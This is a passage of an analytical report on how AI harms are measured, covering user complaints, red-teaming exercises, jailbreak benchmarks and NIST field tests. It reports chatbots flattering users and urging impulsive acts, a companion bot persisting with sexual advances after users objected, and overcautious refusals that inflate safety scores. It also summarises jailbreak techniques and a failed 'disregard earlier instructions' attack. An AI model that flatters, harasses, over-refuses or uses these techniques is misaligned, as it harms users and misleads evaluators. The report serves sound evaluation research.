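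Chatbots are probably harder to audit this way than picture previews. Conversations are private, and the same question can get different answers, so another user may be unable to reproduce a failure. More recently, researchers have tried to give user audits some of the organisation they lack. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that guides users through tests of generative AI and aims to give developers findings they can act on. Schwartz and colleagues recommend inviting members of the public to look for failures that experts might not anticipate, such as those specific to a language or culture. The US standards agency NIST has also tried field testing.

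### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

Complaints require less organisation than an audit and can still make a company act quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes probably weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

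The update did well in most checks before release. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like it. Some of the staff who tested the model by talking to it disliked the change in tone, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against the good results and released the update.

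The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, the company knew from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

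OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it added that its trial had lacked the right measurements and that it should have listened to its testers. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. They also covered some sensitive questions from ordinary users, about topics such as suicide and health, but did not check for a general tendency to flatter.

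OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial users liked the model. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, announce small updates and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.

The favourable trial and the later complaints are consistent. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in 10,000 disliked the flattery enough to complain, a trial with 10,000 people would produce one complaint, while the full release would produce 50,000. A trial's average rating can also rise while some people get dangerous encouragement.

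The complaints came from people who recognised the flattery. Someone who was pleased to have a suspicion about their family confirmed had less reason to object, like the Claude users who gave a thumbs up to distorting chats. A slightly subtler update might have drawn far fewer complaints and stayed in use much longer.

### Complaints about companion chatbots

App reviews are a large public source of complaints. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot, from 2017 to 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240 as false positives, leaving 800.

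In 177 of the 800 reviews, users said Replika persisted with sexual behaviour, often after they objected. In 106, it sent or requested unwanted photos, and 93 described sexual advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription. Another 85 reported that safety measures failed. One person chose the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. At least 21 reviewers said they were minors. These cases are almost the reverse of a jailbreak, because the user was trying to enforce a limit and the chatbot kept crossing it. An attacker looking for forbidden sexual content would have no reason to test whether Replika stopped when asked.

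The 800 reviews are 0.5% of the original collection, but this is not the share of users whom Replika harassed, since most users never write a review. The researchers checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 selected, but not all the ones it rejected, so they may have missed some complaints. To save money, they had also excluded reviews of more than 68 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which could have contained the most detailed accounts. About 40% of the 800 were too vague to place in any context.

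Changes over time are more informative. Harassment complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when Replika extended its erotic selfies to male avatars. (The paper gives the date as December 2023, but its data end before then.) Complaints fell considerably after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023, which suggests that the restriction worked. Press coverage could also have affected what people wrote about, but it would more likely have increased complaints than reduced them.

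Users report verbal abuse as well as harassment. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) records examples, including one in which Replika insulted a user who had just given it a thumbs down. Users rarely complain about harmful behaviour that they welcomed. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) looked for such behaviour by having simulated people talk to Replika. When one of them mentioned drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, Replika offered to help them keep going, which a real user might have welcomed.

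### Volunteers, memory and rare events

Reviews and questionnaires depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Someone who writes a review days after an argument with a chatbot may forget who first raised the subject, and researchers usually can't check the conversation. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by observing whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. The 44% who did had reported more sadness at parting than the rest (65.6 points against 35.9), which suggests that the sadness was real. But the warm versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, so the test is weaker evidence that warmth caused the attachment.

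Volunteers may also differ from the people at greatest risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes that Fang and colleagues paid each participant $100. Participants had to spend at least five minutes a day in conversation and averaged 5.3, so most were probably completing a task rather than looking for company. Kirk and colleagues' sample matched the British census, which makes their averages more believable for the general population, but such a sample includes few people in crisis.

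Medical studies have a similar problem because their participants aren't ill. Kopka and colleagues' survey took about four minutes, and nobody in it was frightened or in pain. Kopka and colleagues reply that people often look up symptoms for somebody else, and that showing everyone fixed results let them isolate how people use advice. Letting participants type their own questions would have been more realistic, but it would have mixed the effect of the advice with differences in how people describe symptoms. Bean and colleagues let participants type their own questions despite this, so the two studies together provide stronger evidence than either does alone.

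These studies are too small to detect rare disasters, however realistic they are. If none of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants had suffered a severe crisis, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.15%, by the rule of three. OpenAI estimates that the same share of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants continuously to protect them, a safeguard that commercial chatbots may lack, and 11% of participants didn't complete the study. Kirk and colleagues say that their results describe the general population, and that reports of mental health crises show a path to serious harm for vulnerable users.

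## Red-team exercises and attack datasets

User studies are too small to catch rare disasters, so developers and researchers also search for them by red teaming, in which people or programs attack the model. Many exercises start from an *attack dataset*, a collection of harmful requests or past attacks that researchers can reuse on new models. The result is usually an attack success rate. Before calculating it, the organisers have to choose which harms to look for, who will attack, what to tell the attackers, how many attempts they get and who will judge the results, and each of these choices excludes some failures.

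Organisers have made these choices very differently. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack its chat models. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked eight language models. The organisers published the tasks and results in a set of slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports automated attacks on three of Anthropic's recent models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

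| | Ganguli and colleagues | DEF CON | Franco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms to look for | Any, with a few suggested topics | 21 set challenges | 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories |
| Attackers | 324 crowdworkers | 2,244 visitors | AI models without safeguards |
| Attempts | 38,961 conversations | 17,469 conversations | 15,652 per model in the main comparison |
| Judge | The attackers themselves | Graders, for conversations that contestants submitted | Five AI models, at least four of which must agree |
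| Success rate | About 35% | 15.5% | 2.7% to 8.2% |

The falling success rates don't show how much safer models have become, because everything else in the table changed too.

### Which harms are on the list

Ganguli and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the crowdworkers looked for the harms that occurred to them. When reviewers labelled 1,000 of the conversations, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying and cheating. Self-harm and child abuse came up less often. The researchers found no attacks that asked for malicious programs, even though the models were trained partly on computer code. They could have suggested such attacks in the instructions, but they didn't want to limit people's creativity. Anthropic's staff got harmful replies by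 asking a model to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data.

The DEF CON organisers set contestants 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to do a sum wrong, invent a landmark, misstate the law or explain how to spy on someone. None was specifically about health advice, self-harm or emotional dependence, although contestants could submit any harmful response for two of them. Contestants also divided their effort unevenly, with 2,350 conversations about the credit card and only 191 about "overcorrection", in which a model treats a minority and a majority group inconsistently.

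A red-team exercise that targets a narrow list of harms can leave out most others. In late 2024, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in English and regional Asian languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The exercise would have revealed little about medical advice, even with many more participants.

Franco's test set is much broader. Its ten categories cover most of the harms that people usually worry about:

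| Category | Examples | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal and economic | Fraud, white-collar crime | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social | Hate speech, harassment | 12.6% |
| Decisions and thinking | Medical advice, psychological manipulation | 9.5% |
| Content and culture | Violence, sexual content | 9.5% |
| Physical safety | Dangerous instructions, self-harm | 8.1% |
| Information and politics | Misinformation, election interference | 7.2% |
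| Intellectual property | Copyright infringement | 5.1% |
| Child safety | Grooming, evading age checks | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | Malware, phishing | 1.2% |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data, surveillance | 1.1% |

The overall attack success rate depends on how many requests of each kind the set contains, and its subcategories range from 28 to 599 requests. Over the whole set, attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 (8.2%) than on Opus 4.8 (5.8%). If Franco had used only the cybersecurity requests, Fable 5.1 would have looked far safer than Opus 4.8 (1.2% against 9.2%).

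Every entry on the list is a harmful aim that an attacking model tries to achieve, including medical advice and overreliance on AI, which sound like problems of everyday use. The medical entries therefore test whether someone can extract bad advice on purpose, not how often the model gives bad advice to a patient who asks sincerely.

### What the attackers are told

Two teams can look for the same harm with very different instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways the instructions differed. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise: the attackers' expertise, the system they attack, the rules they follow,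 the roles they take, how they score results, the format they must use, the time or attempts they have, whether they work at the same time and what they are paid.

Feffer and colleagues then studied the first four in a simulation. They took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life and the narrowest added a particular poison. One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 rewritten sets and tried them on five target models. Of these 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results.

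| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Feffer and colleagues set the level of detail themselves, so that part was a true experiment. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so something else about those texts could explain the differences. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the simulation with a stronger attacker and a stronger target. Human attackers might still respond differently to the same instructions.

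The level of detail in the instructions had a small effect on average but larger effects for some models and types of harm. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% of the time with either of the narrower versions, apparently because naming a severe harm triggered refusals. A team that asked only about the poison might therefore call the model safe, while a team with broad instructions would report more than twice as many successes, some of them probably for milder harms. For psychological harm, however, going from medium to narrow detail raised the success rate across all the models from 16.0% to 22.7%.

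Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is largely a design decision. Finding few harms of some kind is therefore evidence about the instructions as well as the model. The simulation supports this conclusion only indirectly, because it mainly measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they uncovered. The absence of code attacks among the crowdworkers' attempts is more direct evidence, because nothing in their instructions suggested such attacks.

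### Who attacks, and how hard they try

The 38,961 attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers were not all independent. About 50 people produced some 80% of them. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that the workers had enough expertise to judge some replies, such as instructions for making a bomb.

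DEF CON drew a wider range of people, including 220 community college students, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. Contestants had 50 minutes, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, so they had little time for slow attacks. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76% of the submissions for faulty maths and 61% for invented geography, but only 20% for excusing human rights violations.

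The most reliable method was to start from a false premise. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot described its large reserves of high-quality ore. Telling a chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. The organisers' report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that innocent people may "accidentally socially engineer the model" when they mention their preferences or circumstances.

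Attackers looking for factual errors can therefore type much the same thing as ordinary users. But the contestants knew their premise was false, while an ordinary user who believes it has no reason to doubt the answer. The contest also couldn't show how often ordinary questions contain a false premise.

The success rate of automated attacks depends heavily on the method. Franco tried fixed disguises, such as codes and standard role-play templates, nearly 47,000 times on each of two models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and they succeeded in less than 0.2% of attempts. Tree search, in which a program tries many versions of a request and develops the promising ones, succeeded 8.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Testing with disguises alone would have made both models look almost impossible to break.

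*Persuasion*, a single rewording that gives the model a reason to help, worked 0.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.6% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. However, Franco points out that tree search did worse on child safety with the newer attacker, which would be surprising if that attacker were stronger in general. Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but the size of the difference is uncertain because nobody has repeated the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

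An attack's reported success rate can depend more on the number of attempts than on the method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a test in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for a rival. Their attack was counted as successful if any of 392 replies to a request succeeded, while the rival was judged on a single reply. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

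Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 50 times each without a jailbreak. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In a study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Much of the apparent success of jailbreaks may therefore come from repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had set the randomness of the model's replies very high, so a user who repeatedly pressed "retry" might not do as well.

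### Who decides that an attack worked

Anthropic's crowdworkers rated how successful their own attacks were. When three other people rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement was low. It was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

Later researchers mostly let software decide what counted as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let the evaluating model decide.

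To see how much the evaluator matters, Wan and colleagues attacked two older Meta models with one method and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automatic evaluators. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Both extremes came from the same 520 replies by Llama 3:

| Evaluator | Replies counted as successful attacks | Also counted by the human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 10 | 10 |
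| Human annotator | 26 | 26 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 40 | 6 |

The HarmBench classifier, which comes from a widely used attack dataset, missed 16 of the 26 attacks that the annotator counted as successful, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation and missed most of these too. It also flagged 34 replies that the annotator did not count as successes. Of those, 32 look like refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or other weapons, and a tool that checks only the reply can flag a refusal because it mentions a bomb.

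The choice of evaluator could reverse a comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 3 safer than Llama 2, but OpenAI's tool rated it more dangerous. The annotator, who was one of the researchers, found little difference, with attack success rates of 5.0% for Llama 3 and 4.2% for Llama 2. Someone else might have labelled some replies differently, but no reasonable standard would count a plain refusal as a successful attack.

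Some disagreements are about what counts as a successful attack. An evaluator can check whether the model *complied* with the request or whether its reply *could cause harm*. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. The model has complied, but its reply is unlikely to harm anyone. An evaluator that only searches for refusal phrases would still count this as a successful attack.

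A judge who reads only the opening of a reply can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. Franco found replies that began by refusing to help with emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A model can cause harm even when the user requests nothing forbidden, as the bromide case shows.

Wan and colleagues' standard for a successful attack depended on the topic. For weapons and hacking, they counted any reply that gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, they required a plausible harmful consequence. This is a sensible compromise, but it means that an attack counted as successful may have produced useless instructions.

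Franco tried to reduce the problem with a panel of five judges from different companies. The judges differed in strictness, with one confirming 20% of the replies it saw and another 66.5%. Fable 5.1's success rate would be 9.9% if only one judge had to agree and 4.1% if all five did. Fable 5 was the hardest to break at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swapped ranks at the two most lenient ones.

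### Why success rates are hard to compare

The success rate at DEF CON depends on which conversations are counted. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports 15.5%, which is the 2,702 accepted submissions divided by all 17,469 conversations, including those that contestants abandoned. Dividing by only the 6,384 conversations that contestants submitted for grading gives 42.3%, but this leaves out most of their failures. (The organisers' slides give 45.39%, perhaps because some submissions went ungraded.)

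Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately. Many requests labeled harmful are harmless, so rates based on them fail the second condition. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that helpfully answers harmless requests gets a worse safety score.

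Errors by the judge can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose half of all attacks truly succeed on each model. On model A's replies, the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. On model B's replies, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but it reports a success rate of 46% for A and 60% for B.

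Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attacks in Franco's main comparison, and Opus 4.8 gave none to 9%. Among the attacks that got a reply, tree search succeeded almost equally often on both models (9.7% and 10.1%), so Fable 5's advantage against tree search came mainly from declining to answer. Declining does protect against attackers, but a model that also refused ordinary questions would be less useful to its users, and an attack success rate would not measure that loss.

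These objections matter less when the purpose is to find and fix failures. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that one harmful reply can prove that a failure is possible, whatever the success rate.

### Testers who play ordinary users

The stronger criticism is that red teams search in the wrong places. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse attack datasets. Nineteen worked on single prompts, and only three studied conversations with several exchanges. Twenty saw red teaming mainly as a search for prompts that succeed. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that this approach favours harms that are easy to measure and overlooks who is using the system, in what setting and over how many exchanges.

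Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers focus on flaws in single models and neglect how models, users and other systems interact. They want red teaming to begin before anyone builds the product, by asking whether AI is needed at all, and to continue until the company retires the product. The teams they propose would include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where people will use the system.

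Microsoft's red team already does some of what these critics want. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. In one operation, testers held long conversations with a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without giving either a gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and recorded the gender of the people in the pictures. Because the prompts were ordinary and the testers repeated them, the exercise comes close to measuring a base rate, at least for those prompts.

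Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is "probably worse" when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. Like the critics, these Microsoft testers say that most safety research nevertheless assumes hostile intent.

The two accounts also describe different groups. Fifteen of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about public datasets than about tests inside companies. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own employer's work. Two of their five case studies involve ordinary users, but they don't say how common such tests were among the more than 80 operations. It seems that red teams can look for everyday harms, and that the published datasets mostly aren't designed to find them.

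Other organisers have moved in the same direction. The Integrity Institute's *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (2025) describes a workshop in which participants played users of a "virtual therapist" and a history tutor. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses public exercises that focus on communities' own concerns. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer recounts that contestants at DEF CON in 2024 had to find major flaws in a model rather than one-off jailbreaks. CSET welcomes that contest's greater rigour in *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*.

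Unlike incident reports and complaints, red teaming can also reveal a harm before it has a victim. Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech software and showed that the combination could hold a scam conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a possible real-world harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. A team that does this can test for harms that no incident database contains.

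### What playing the user can't reveal

Even a realistic red team learns little about how often a failure occurs in normal use. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that when they find a prompt that produces a harmful reply, they may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another. They also can't tell from the exercise how many users will type that prompt.

The red team's success rates apply to attacks, not to all interactions. Franco overlooks this when arguing that, with millions of interactions a day, success rates of a few per cent mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. At a success rate of 8.2%, 10,000 attacks a day would produce about 820 harmful outputs, and 100 attacks would produce about eight. The red-team exercise doesn't show how many attacks happen each day, so the estimate needs evidence from conversation logs.

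Harms that build up slowly are also hard to provoke in a short test. Most of the crowdworkers' conversations had between one and four exchanges, and the average at DEF CON was 9.4 messages, counting both sides. Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks to observe signs of dependence on a chatbot. Dependence can develop even if no single reply breaks a rule, and a judge who grades replies one at a time would then have nothing to mark as a success.

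Ordinary mistakes get little attention for a different reason. An attacker gains nothing from a wrong painkiller dose that the model would give to anyone who asked, and a question about doses doesn't belong in a dataset of forbidden requests. DEF CON's maths challenge was an exception, but the contestants were trying to get wrong answers and submitted only the conversations where they thought they had succeeded. The 76% acceptance rate therefore doesn't show how often someone who wants the right answer gets a wrong one.

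Testers also cannot observe the effect on a real user. A tester who plays a distressed person can judge whether a reply sounds dangerous, but not what someone in that state would do after reading it. Bean and colleagues' medical study showed that a good reply to a tester does not guarantee that real users will benefit.

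## The same systems tested with ordinary users and with attackers

Red-team results and evidence from everyday use usually come from different models, years and judges, so a gap between them may have little to do with who was asking. A few studies avoid most of this problem by testing the same systems both ways. One gives testers different goals, another sends the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, and a third sorts real users' messages by apparent intent. All three test systems that only reply in text, not agents that operate a computer, where an ordinary instruction can itself lead to damage.

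### Three mild tasks at NIST

NIST, the US standards agency, ran the most direct comparison in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three tasks. The tasks were discussing a TV series without giving away later episodes (TV Spoilers), adapting recipes to a person's diet (Meal Planner) and planning travel (Pathfinder).

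NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, red teamers and *field testers*, who used the applications as ordinary users would. On TV Spoilers, for example, the red teamers tried to extract plot twists, while the field testers asked about a series and hoped not to see any. Annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, and both groups of testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application doesn't do its job properly. Each overall score for red teaming or field testing is the average of the annotators' score and the testers' score.

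| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, overall | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, overall | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

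Pathfinder and Meal Planner scored worse with red teamers, but TV Spoilers scored worse with field testers. That reversal comes entirely from the field testers' own ratings, since the annotators scored all three applications slightly worse in red teaming. It therefore doesn't establish that everyday use of TV Spoilers is riskier than an attack on it.

Those testers gave TV Spoilers the best possible score, 0.0, for not revealing spoilers, but 5.00 for each of unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction. An application that says very little about the plot could easily get such ratings. The reversal also depends on how the ratings were averaged. According to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), NIST used medians to summarise field testing. The median of the field testers' five ratings (0.0, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 5.00) is 5.00, but the mean is 3.33. With the mean, the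 overall field-testing score would be 3.46, slightly below the 3.55 for red teaming, so there would be no reversal.

The annotators' label for breaking the application's rules comes closest to measuring harmful output. On this label, red teaming scored higher than field testing for Pathfinder (3.87 against 3.42), TV Spoilers (5.40 against 3.26) and Meal Planner (4.24 against 2.50). The difference is largest for TV Spoilers, the application that seemed to work worst for ordinary users. But NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so the label combines leaks with excessive caution. This may be why annotators recorded violations in field tests where users reported no spoilers. Users may also have missed some spoilers, since a person who hasn't seen an episode may not recognise a plot twist from it.

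The two sets of scores don't measure quite the same things. For red teaming, the annotators' score included how unnatural the dialogue was, which added a rating of about 5 for each application. If we average only the seven labels that NIST used for both groups, Meal Planner's scores are 3.57 and 3.56, and the other two applications' scores differ by about 0.2 between the groups. The testers' ratings are even less comparable, because the red teamers' score combines their number of successful attacks with the relevance of the replies, while the field testers' score covers helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, satisfaction and rule-breaking.

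The sample was also small, with 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Greenberg and colleagues had no estimate of the uncertainty in the scores and warn against using the scores to rank models. Even if none of the 19 field testers had met a serious failure, the true rate could have been as high as about 15%. In its programme design, NIST envisages much larger field tests, possibly with several thousand participants over multiple sessions.

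Meal Planner got its worst score, 6.30, on eight scripted prompts rather than with ordinary users or attackers. The prompts included requests for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for a vegetarian or someone with nut allergies. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the model may perform poorly on scripted prompts, or that the script may not have resembled real use. Missed problems can't fully explain the difference, because the annotators also gave the field-test dialogues a much lower score, 3.56.

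*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses mild tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. Travel errors represent confident falsehoods in general, and spoilers represent dangerous information such as details of biological materials. Travel errors are a reasonable stand-in, because a model may invent a landmark in much the same way as it invents a medical fact. Spoilers are a weaker one, because developers train models specifically to withhold help with weapons, and few train them to withhold spoilers. A model that leaks spoilers may still be good at protecting more dangerous information.

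### The same request, plain and disguised

The industry and research consortium MLCommons has tested requests that are openly harmful. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They sent each request as written and again with jailbreaks applied. An automatic judge assessed all the replies under the same safety standard. Their main measure is the *Resilience Gap*:

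Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Jailbreaks therefore made unsafe replies about 1.7 times as common.

The 11.08% is a failure rate for plain harmful requests, but everyday requests are mostly harmless. The gap therefore estimates how much a jailbreak helps someone who wants forbidden help. It doesn't compare how often attackers and ordinary users get harmful outputs. Maple and colleagues also left out medical, legal and financial advice. Their safety standard allows full answers on these subjects if the model adds a disclaimer, which a person using a jailbreak would ignore. The omission makes sense for a jailbreak test, but it excludes advice that ordinary users are likely to follow.

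The 264 requests also aren't typical of plain harmful requests. Maple and colleagues tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models, kept those that had produced at least two unsafe replies, and from these favoured the prompts that most models had handled safely. The benchmark therefore excludes requests that every model refused and is unlikely to include ones that most models answered.

The effect of jailbreaks varied greatly between hazards:

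| Hazard | Unsafe replies to plain requests | Unsafe replies under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The highest rate among the 11 hazards is 13 times the lowest for plain requests, but only about 1.5 times the lowest under attack, where rates range from 14.78% to 22.66%. Maple and colleagues explain that models refuse plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, so jailbreaks have the most refusals to overcome on those topics. For suicide and self-harm, plain requests worked almost as well as attacks. People in distress will often ask plainly, so a developer who wants to protect them should start with the replies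 to plain requests.

Some of these rates depend on very few unsafe replies. Eight models each received 24 plain requests per hazard, for 192 replies in total, so the 1.56% for violent crimes means that three of them were unsafe.

The judge may also have made the rates under attack look higher and more alike than they were. On human-labelled replies to jailbreaks, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It can't have been that inaccurate in the benchmark, because every hazard would then have had a measured rate of at least 37.9%. But a smaller error would be enough to change the result. If the judge made no mistakes on plain requests, caught every unsafe reply to a jailbreak and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones, the true rate of unsafe replies under attack would be 9.6%, which is below the 11.08% for plain requests. The rate for violent crimes would still rise, from 1.56% to 7.4%. The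 finding that jailbreaks weaken the strongest safeguards is therefore more robust than the finding that they raise the average rate.

### When asking plainly works better

Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain form. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A model may give a harmless reply because it can't follow the disguised request. The judge may miss an unsafe reply because the reply is also disguised. Or the model may refuse because it recognises the form of a jailbreak, even though it would have answered the plain request.

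The results don't show which explanation is right. If the model was confused, a more capable successor might understand the request and comply. If it recognised the jailbreak, a malicious person would do better to ask openly. The model might also then refuse harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, so the novelist with a gory scene could find it harder to get help than someone who bluntly asks for something worse.

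The average gap of 7.57 points describes few of the models well. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Maple and colleagues consider this difference preliminary because they tested so few models. One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate one attack and select the settings for others, so the attacks may have been unusually effective against it.

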